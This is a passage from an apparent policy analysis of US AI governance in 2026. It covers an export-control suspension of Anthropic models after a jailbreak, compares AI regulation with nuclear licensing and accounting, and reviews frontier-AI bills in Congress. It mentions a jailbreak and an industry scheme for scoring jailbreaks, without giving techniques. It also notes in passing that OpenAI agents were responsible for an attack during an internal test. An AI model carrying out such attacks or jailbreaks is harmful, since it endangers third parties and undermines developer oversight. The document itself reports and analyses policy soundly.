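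The government could reply that a foreign rival can learn a model's abilities from its answers through distillation, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review draws a close comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

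The government would have a stronger case if it controlled something narrower. Rozenshtein considers model weights, which the diffusion rule covered, the clearest candidate because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix a jailbreak. Rozenshtein also thinks some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

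Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely available software. If the government argued that giving access to a model counts as releasing it, it would have trouble avoiding this exception, because by that reasoning Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days before the letter. The exception would not have helped with Mythos 5.

In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a less sceptical export attorney sets out a reading in which the system worked as designed. Under this reading, officials who think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

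No court settled the dispute. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after those developers lost access to Fable 5, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the ban ended.

### How hawks and safety advocates responded

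Jay Obernolte had cosponsored the Chip Security Act and opposed the legal basis of Biden's reporting duty. On 18 June he, another Republican and two Democrats asked Lutnick for the legal authority, technical evaluations and review process behind the ban, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Duncan (2026) reports that they also asked whether rival companies should expect the same treatment. So at least one supporter of chip controls questioned the government's use of export-control power on an American model.

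John Moolenaar's position on Lutnick's letter is harder to infer. In April, before the ban, he promised to work for a law restricting China's access to American technology through distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China. That aim is much narrower than cutting off Britain and Canada.

Sacks defended the ban, although he had praised Trump for ending Biden's rules and would complain a month later about plans for federal agencies to approve models before release. He could argue that an emergency order against one company is different from a permanent approval system, but one difference is that the order gave Anthropic no chance to prepare.

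The ban does badly on the hawks' own test, which is how a measure affects the American lead. It took a leading American model off the market for about 19 days, or 0.6 months, six times the delay assumed for the reporting duty in the toy model. That is an upper limit on the delay to American development, because the letter did not stop Anthropic's American staff from working on the model. Chinese developers who were distilling Fable 5 lost at most the same 19 days. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the ban would also convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home.

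Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, called the ban "simply cartoonish" coming from an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He also guessed that some people worried about extinction from AI might welcome anything that slowed its development.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticized the use of export-control power on an American model. He wanted the government to be able to block advanced models in extraordinary cases, but through a clear process that treats companies alike. He said that, based on what was known, this decision did not meet that standard and put America's edge in AI at risk.

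### Narrowing, keeping or replacing the power

Lutnick's letter did not mention American customers, but it took a product away from them without a public standard or a hearing. BIS could not have used the reporting requirement that Trump revoked to do this. The R Street Institute calls the ban the mandatory preclearance that the June order had ruled out. That is a fair description of the ban's practical effect, because Anthropic could not offer either model to foreigners until Lutnick agreed, but it goes too far legally, since the order left agencies' other powers intact.

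R Street concludes that the power itself is the problem. It argues that export controls need something physical to track, whereas a foreigner can disguise their location online or ask an American to pass on a model's answers. This is a good argument against trying to sort users by nationality, but a developer can still shut off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 within hours. R Street's stronger objections are that a future administration could use the same kind of letter against any company it disliked, and that foreign governments now have a reason to avoid depending on American AI.

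Kessler drew the opposite lesson, telling the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June order. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request before their wider release in July. Supporters of this approach can point out that the letter produced a new safeguard in less than three weeks, without a new law.

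Export-control power is poorly suited to dealing with unsafe models because it depends on who uses a model, not on how safe the model is. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the same jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to review which foreign nationals can access such models. The better companies get at checking this, the less a similar letter would affect American users. It could still disrupt work on an unreleased model by excluding foreign employees, but it would not affect a model that only Americans used.

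Anthropic, Rozenshtein and Carson all favour a public process with known rules, and Anthropic and Rozenshtein want Congress to write those rules into law. A statute could set the evidence the government needs, the time a company has to respond and where it can appeal. Mayer Brown writes that BIS could take a smaller step on its own by publishing the technical parameters that make a model a concern and adding such models to a temporary category on its control list. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

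Any such rules would need a way to judge jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same things.

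A law of this kind would go well beyond compute reporting. Officials might have learned from BIS's quarterly reports that Fable 5 was coming, but not about a jailbreak that someone found after its release.

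## Nuclear law, which licenses at home and controls exports

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, both to run a nuclear reactor in Ohio and to sell one to Japan. So a country can restrict exports of a technology and also license it at home. Whether nuclear law is a good precedent for AI depends on why Congress wanted nuclear licences and how much chips have in common with uranium.

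### From government monopoly to private licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 at first did not allow private commercial use of atomic energy, which gave the government a virtual monopoly under a new Atomic Energy Commission. The act emphasised weapons and secrecy and mentioned peaceful uses only in passing, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

By 1954, according to the NRC's account, the same Cold War calculations that had kept companies out led officials to let them in. The Atomic Energy Act of that year allowed private firms to own and run nuclear plants under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. Congress also told the commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety, which the NRC's *History* calls a difficult goal. In 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave regulation to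 the NRC. The Commerce Department now has a similar mix of jobs in AI, since it promotes American industry, licenses chip exports and runs CAISI.

The NRC licenses exports of reactors, enrichment plants and nuclear material. The Commerce Department handles more ordinary goods with nuclear uses, such as special steels and reactor simulators. The Energy Department controls technical assistance, such as an American engineer's advice on running a foreign enrichment plant. Its rules define sensitive nuclear technology to include non-public information important for building or operating such a plant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). Model weights are probably the closest equivalent to this information in AI.

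Nuclear law also restricts information inside the United States. The same rules define "Restricted Data" as all data on the design of atomic weapons, the production of bomb material or its use in generating energy, unless the government has declassified it. By contrast, Biden's order only required companies to report on their model weights.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 set most of the conditions for a nuclear export licence, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*. The buyer's country must accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must guard the material adequately, keep it out of nuclear explosives and get American approval before passing it to another country. A country without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work,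 not just on what it bought from the United States. The president can waive this last condition, but Congress can review the waiver. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a comparable role in chip sales.

### One measure for uranium at home and abroad

Special nuclear material is plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium is much more useful to a bomb-maker than a kilogram of reactor fuel, so regulators convert both into "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent:

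effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium x (share of uranium-235)^2

The export rules and the domestic accounting rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 74.4 Definitions*, use the same formula. Suppose a fuel factory holds 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent:

1,000 x 0.05^2 = 2.5 effective kilograms

By comparison, 6 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent comes to 4.86 effective kilograms, nearly twice the figure for the larger batch, even though the larger batch contains nine times as much uranium-235.

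The Code of Federal Regulations requires an American factory with more than one effective kilogram of such low-enriched material to have an accounting system approved by the NRC. The system must confirm that the material is present, resolve any sign that some is missing, and help investigators recover missing material. An exporter can send up to 0.001 effective kilograms to most countries without applying for a licence. At 5 percent enrichment, that is 400 grams of uranium, so the factory would need a specific licence to export its 1,000 kg.

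| | Sent to another American factory | Exported to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission** | Both factories need a licence to hold the material | The sender also needs a licence for the export |
| **Transfer report** | Sender reports by the end of the next working day, receiver within ten days | Sender fills in its part of the same report |
| **Checks afterwards** | The receiver's NRC-approved accounting system | IAEA safeguards |
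| **Passing it on to someone else** | Another transfer report | Usually the Energy Department's approval, if the material goes to another country |

The transfer report is compulsory from one gram of uranium-235. A factory must also tell the NRC about a theft within an hour of discovering it. To find out whether anything is missing, it compares its books with a physical count:

inventory difference = opening stock + additions - removals - closing stock

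A factory that starts with 50 kg of uranium-235, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and then finds 59 kg has an inventory difference of 1 kg. The difference may be measurement error rather than theft, because nobody can measure uranium perfectly as it passes through a factory. For low-enriched material, the NRC requires twice the standard error of the measurements to stay below 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25 percent of the active inventory, whichever is larger. Chips are easier to account for because they come in whole units with serial numbers.

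The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules use total processing performance, while its 2024 proposal for domestic reporting used plain operations per second. Converting one into the other is simple, but with a single measure a company could have counted its chips once and used the total for both purposes. The limits could still differ, as they do for uranium.

The most demanding nuclear accounting rules apply to very few sites. In 2002, two licensed facilities were in the strictest category and one, which was closing down, was in the next, according to the Federal Register's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002). BIS similarly expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies.

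### What the licences were for

Congress had several reasons for controlling nuclear technology at home. In 1946 its main concerns were secrecy and weapons, and the rules on Restricted Data still reflect them. Reactor licences became necessary once private companies could run plants, because an accident could harm the public. The accounting rules are mainly about theft, so they sort material by its "strategic significance", which depends on how useful it is in a weapon rather than how dangerous it is to factory workers.

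Reactor licensing is a precedent for someone who wants to license AI models because they might cause accidents, but it does little to persuade a China hawk who thinks such accidents are unlikely. The accounting rules for nuclear material are more useful for persuading such a person, because they serve national security and would make sense even if reactors never failed. The NRC counts uranium in American factories to keep it from people who might steal it, not to stop the United States from getting nuclear weapons, which it already has. A register of American chips would have a similar purpose if it helped investigators catch smugglers who buy from American resellers.

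The timing of the 1954 act weakens the precedent. Congress was opening up a government monopoly, so a licence gave companies a freedom they had not had before, whereas Biden's reporting duty imposed a new burden on an industry that had grown up without one. But the act also shows that a government can regulate its own companies while competing with a dangerous power. Officials in 1954 worried about the Soviet Union at least as much as hawks now worry about China, and they still required licences from the companies they let into the industry for Cold War reasons.

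Nuclear export law gives hawks some support for treating Americans and foreigners differently. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but not the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States. A hawk could cite this in favour of tracking chips in Malaysia and not in Texas. But the United States keeps its own detailed accounts of American nuclear material anyway, and some American companies also have to report under an agreement with the IAEA.

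Nuclear export rules also have a different target from chip controls. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, are on the NRC's list of restricted destinations. China is on neither that list nor the list of embargoed countries, although other limits on nuclear sales to China exist. According to the Federal Register, the NRC brought its export rules into line with the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2014. China and Russia both belong to that group. Nuclear export controls were designed largely to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons, an aim that rivals can share. China has no comparable reason to help the United States keep Chinese companies short of chips.

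### How chips differ from uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes AI and nuclear weapons as more different than alike, but identifies one useful similarity: both require physical inputs that few countries or companies can supply.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, that nobody can control access to chips as tightly as access to uranium or plutonium, and that AI's value increases gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

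The variety of uses for AI chips is a good reason not to license every chip. Enriched uranium has few uses besides weapons, reactors and medicine, while the same AI chip can be used to forecast the weather, recommend videos or train a frontier model. A high licensing threshold reduces this problem by exempting most of the hospitals, banks and universities that use AI chips.

AI Frontiers argues that chips are hard to control, citing large-scale smuggling. It also expects export controls only to delay China, which will learn to make its own chips. Nuclear controls have also been evaded, and both Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite them. But chip controls have been evaded on a much larger scale, proportionally, if Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Domestic reporting would be easier to enforce because officials would mostly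 deal with large companies that operate openly.

But because the value of chips is a matter of degree, they need less exact accounting than nuclear material. The strictest tier of the domestic nuclear rules begins at 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, because even a small theft could contribute to a bomb. Losing five H100s would barely matter. BIS could use a chip register to identify which companies could carry out the largest training runs, even if the register missed quite a lot of hardware.

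Uranium-235 also decays so slowly, with a half-life of about 700 million years, that a limit based on its weight means the same thing decades later. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^21 in ten years. Congress could copy the structure of nuclear accounting for compute, but it would have to let someone revise the limits.

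The most serious difference is that model weights can be copied. A stolen kilogram of uranium shows up as a shortfall in the factory's inventory, but a company whose weights are copied still has them, so nothing would be missing from a count. Nuclear-style accounting could therefore track chips but not detect stolen models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that Sastry and colleagues recognised this limit in their case for regulating compute. They also pointed out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Signed replies from the chips might partly make up for that.

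The government also had more power over the nuclear industry at the start, because it had developed the technology itself and could set terms before letting companies use it. Private companies designed and bought most of today's AI chips. Congress can still regulate these chips, as it does many privately developed products, but their owners have more to lose and more reason to resist.

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. The works on domestic safety rules are fairly recent and rather optimistic. Several recommend a single outside regulator with technical expertise, like the NRC. Others want developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set level. The review also contains a warning for export controls. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international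 control of nuclear technology because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) tries to combine domestic regulation with export controls. Under its proposal, countries could buy large quantities of advanced chips if they tracked their chips and followed international safeguards, and members would have to apply these rules at home. The United States would thus have to accept the same kind of tracking it wants from buyers, which is more than the NPT requires of it and more than most hawks have offered.

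AI Frontiers also supports regulating AI. Its preferred examples include the Food and Drug Administration, whose requirements companies must meet before they can sell a medicine. In May 2026, some officials suggested taking this approach to AI, which would be far stricter than requiring companies to file reports with BIS.

### Did licensing hold back nuclear power?

A China hawk can reply that nuclear power is a warning against licensing AI at home. The United States invented the technology, regulated it heavily and ended up building few new reactors. On this view, China could overtake the United States in AI if Washington regulated it the same way.

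President Trump seems to share this view of nuclear regulation. On 23 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14300, which the NRC says required a ["wholesale revision"] of its regulations and guidance. In October 2026 the commission finished a rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has authorised. Supporters of the rule, including the Heritage Foundation, called the traditional route slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Another new rule puts most contested reactor applications on an 18-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

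Even that faster schedule would be far too slow for AI models. Recent estimates put the American lead at four to nine months, so a developer that waited 18 months for permission could lose all of it. In the toy model, an 18-month wait would be 180 times the delay from the reporting duty. This is a strong argument against reactor-style licences for AI models.

It is harder to say how much licensing slowed nuclear power, because complaints that it is slow and expensive don't separate its effect from other problems. From the 1970s, American utilities also faced high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand. Reactors cost much more than planned, partly because safety requirements changed during construction. Licensing can clearly delay a reactor, but France also required licences and built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity, which suggests that licensing need not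 stop a country from building many of them.

The Union of Concerned Scientists was among those sceptical of the data rule, which opponents feared could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself. But the NRC has also been losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". Losing them could make reviews slower and less careful. This matters for AI because few officials have the skills to assess a frontier model.

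Under licensing, a utility can't start building until it has permission, whereas accounting rules let a fuel factory keep working while it counts its uranium and files its reports. BIS's proposal was much closer to accounting, since a developer could have started training without waiting for an answer. Nuclear history is weak evidence that reporting requirements grow into licensing, as a hawk might still fear, because Congress required licences from the moment it let companies into the industry.

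Trump's reforms mostly change how the NRC licenses and supervises companies. A July 2026 proposal combined 17 changes to reactor licensing, according to Power Magazine. The NRC has also limited its independent safety committee to novel and significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). In June the NRC (2026) proposed replacing detailed security requirements with performance standards. Another June proposal would speed up construction of fuel factories, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). Many of the final rules are not due until early 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), so the accounting requirements could still change.

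One completed reform, the Sunset Rule, already affects both the accounting and the export regulations, according to the NRC. Under the rule, a section in each on who can issue binding interpretations will expire on 8 January 2027 unless the commission extends it. The rule set no expiry date for the duty to report stolen uranium within an hour.

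## Whether a coalition built on export controls can carry domestic thresholds

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers both domestic and export licences for nuclear technology. For AI, Congress has handled domestic rules and export controls separately. By early December 2026, three chip bills were close to becoming law through the defence bill, but Congress had passed no law on the companies that build frontier models in the United States. AI safety groups had campaigned for chip controls alongside China hawks, so the same alliance might seem a promising source of votes for a domestic law.

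### How safety groups came to campaign on chips

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the CAIS Action Fund both backed domestic oversight before they campaigned for chip controls. ARI, whose president Brad Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, defended Biden's order in late 2024. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, was one of three formal sponsors of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

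In July 2025, when the administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, ARI circulated a paper on Capitol Hill that, according to Axios, argued the H20 was still among the best chips on the market for running AI models. John Moolenaar defended the earlier ban on H20 sales, and a United Steelworkers representative asked whether the government was trading away American jobs. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Senator Tom Cotton on keeping chips from "the Chinese Communists" and compares selling chips to China with selling F-35 fighter jets.

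The alliance gave hawks technical support. ARI could explain why a chip that Nvidia had weakened for China was still useful there, and the CAIS Action Fund could point to working prototypes for location checks. Safety groups got an issue on which Republicans would listen to them and a policy that might give American developers more time to be careful.

It is hard to show that the groups changed any decision. Trump allowed sales of the H20 anyway, and then of the much more powerful H200, and Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The chip bills got their best chance after the Megaspeed affair, which was about espionage and smuggling.

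The agreement did not extend to domestic rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. ARI, which agreed with Obernolte on chips, opposed him on preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and that Carson called preemption a "generational mistake".

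### Presenting reporting as export enforcement

A supporter of domestic oversight could present a register of American chips to hawks as a way to catch smugglers. Washington has so far avoided creating one, both in Bill Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act and in BIS's remote-access rule. The Banks and Gillibrand bill on Pentagon suppliers comes closer. It shows that a hawk will support reports about theft, but that is not the same as supporting reports about training runs.

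The enforcement argument also can't justify a training threshold. A chip register would help find missing chips, but knowing that Google plans a training run of 10^26 operations wouldn't help catch a smuggler in Singapore.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, connects exports to domestic law in a more promising way. He says Washington had to improvise the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models with a "blunt trade instrument" because it had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown (Lieu). His argument could appeal to people who dislike arbitrary power even more than regulation. Obernolte had questioned the ban's legal basis and a month later introduced a bill that would limit such orders.

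### What lawmakers traded instead

Hawks could in principle have voted for a domestic bill in return for safety groups' help on chips. There is no public evidence of such a deal. Safety groups had little to offer because the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act without recorded opposition. If the chip provisions pass with the defence bill, the groups will have even less to bargain with.

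Lawmakers did discuss adopting federal safety rules in return for preempting state AI laws. An early attempt at preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in Trump's tax and spending bill, included no such rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted with the majority. The vote left states free to regulate, and that September California enacted SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 operations. But a senator could have voted against the moratorium to protect children or musicians in their state without wanting developers to report training runs.

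Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a law that would override many of them. Lieu's office replied that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Despite the order, New York enacted its own 10^26 threshold later that month.

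Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 offered federal duties in exchange for preemption of state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan argued that a framework had to be bipartisan to survive changes of government, and that AI risks "don't stop at state lines" (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

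### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one.

The duties increase with the size of the company, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

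- Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the time it releases it. It would also have to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about serious incidents, such as loss of control or theft of weights.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly outside audit.
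- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed evaluator with access to its records at any time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts roughly five such companies.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company could ask for a hearing and go to court. No other federal power could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so Lutnick could not have used an export-control letter to do the same. But he might still have called his letter an ordinary export measure.

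In return, states could not impose new duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

ARI titled its 2026 assessment of the bill *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. The timing matters because developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks.

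After the November election Trahan began rewriting the bill. The version she summarized on 19 November would preempt weaker state laws but keep stronger ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

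The original bargain appealed to developers mainly because it offered a single set of rules. A floor gives up much of that benefit, since California could still add requirements. Trahan's revision is therefore closer to what ARI asked for, but the change may lose the bill its best-known supporter of chip controls.

### Other domestic proposals

| Proposal | Coverage | Main duties | Sponsors | Status on 1 December 2026 |
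|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Take part in Energy Department testing before release | Hawley and Blumenthal | Not law |
| **FRONTIER Act**, July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties by revenue and spending | Model reports, incident reports, audits | Obernolte, Trahan and others | In House committees |
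| **FRONTIER Act**, November revision | Text unpublished | Wider incident reports, audits of self-improvement | Trahan, without Obernolte so far | Summary only |
| **AI Kill Switch Act**, July 2026 | Over $100 million of computing and $500 million in revenue | Ability to shut systems down, incident reports, obedience to emergency orders | Lieu, Moran and others | In House committee |
| **SAFE AI Act**, November 2026 | "Frontier" AI, undefined in the announcement | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Outline |
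| **Anthropic's draft**, October 2026 | Very large models and a revenue or spending test, in the framework behind it | Tests, safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluation | None | Private draft |

Josh Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is the clearest case of a China hawk endorsing a domestic compute threshold. It goes well beyond Biden's reporting duty. A developer could not release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in the testing programme, and would have to hand over the model's weights and training data on request. Hawley's support rested on his existing distrust of the companies, not on export controls.

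Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* announces ARI's support and connects the two events. But the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might well not have covered the attack, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

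A new product could also escape the bill for a while, because the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If the Department of Homeland Security applied that test to each model separately, a model released in March could not qualify until the following January. The department could fix this in its required annual update of the coverage rules.

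The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and a power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would also let states go further, and Celeste Maloy, the Republican among its three authors, says she wants Utah to be able to write its own safeguards.

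Anthropic supports both chip controls and domestic rules, but its draft bill divided safety advocates. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the judge would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim does consider its provisions on company security better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

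Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Its draft bill would override some state laws, so whether the two positions conflict depends on whether the bill is strong. Charlie Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language. People who agree on both export controls and domestic regulation can evidently still disagree about what a domestic law should contain.

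### What the thresholds do now

Hawley's bill and the FRONTIER Act as introduced both use the compute threshold from Biden's executive order. The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets its threshold by the cost of computing, at the same $100 million as SB 1047. Bills therefore still use compute thresholds, mostly in combination with tests of company size.

The purpose of compute thresholds has changed, though. Biden's order used the threshold to make companies report their compute. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no duty to report planned training runs or large clusters. In the summary, the threshold only determines who has to publish safety information and report incidents.

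Suppose a laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, earns nothing, and trains a model with 2 x 10^26 operations for its own use. BIS's 2024 proposal would have required it to report the training run in advance. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report serious incidents, but not to publish a release report, because it releases no model, or to register, because its revenue is too low. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the laboratory, but Anthropic's framework would because of its spending.

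The June draft defined large developers by revenue alone, which left a bigger gap of this kind that the FRONTIER Act only partly closed. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the gap the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it, even if gains in training efficiency made a lower threshold necessary. This restriction reassures small companies and makes the bill easier to pass.

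### Members who support both kinds of bill

The table draws on FastDemocracy for the Chip Security Act and PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* for Lieu's bill. The sponsors' announcements confirm the leading names.

| Member of the House | Domestic bill | Role |
|---|---|---|
| **Ted Lieu**, Democrat, California | AI Kill Switch Act | Sponsor |
| **Jay Obernolte**, Republican, California | FRONTIER Act | Sponsor |
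| **Nathaniel Moran**, Republican, Texas | AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced it with Lieu |
| **Steve Cohen**, Democrat, Tennessee | AI Kill Switch Act | Cosponsor since 1 October |
| **Brad Sherman**, Democrat, California | AI Kill Switch Act | Cosponsor since 1 October |
| **Mike Lawler**, Republican, New York | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Introduced it with Jacobs and Beyer |
| **Josh Gottheimer**, Democrat, New Jersey | Stop Rogue AI Act | Sponsor |

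The last two bills are milder. Lawler's would require companies to provide information on how they build and train their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). Gottheimer's would have NIST write security standards for organisations that use AI agents.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors. Together with the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act and the members who wrote the SAFE AI Act, that makes 21 different members. At least five of them, nearly a quarter, also sponsored the Chip Security Act, whose known sponsors make up only about 8 percent of the House. Support for the two kinds of bill therefore overlaps more than chance would predict. The most likely explanation is that a few members work on AI and sponsor many AI bills.

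But most of the 21 were not on the chip bill. The leaders of the chip campaign, including Huizenga, Bill Foster, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, were also missing from the domestic lists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 cosponsors of the FRONTIER Act as of mid-November, which would mean six more members had joined, so the overlap may have grown.

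This looks more like a separate majority forming than an extension of the chip alliance. In November, Moran became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Cruz complained about "doomsday" scenarios in earlier debates, so his involvement is a bigger change than another signature from Lieu would be.

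Such a group has some public support. In a 2026 Annenberg survey, 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 percent of Republicans (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The question was about regulation in general, and very few respondents can have had a view on compute thresholds.

### The price of arguing from the race

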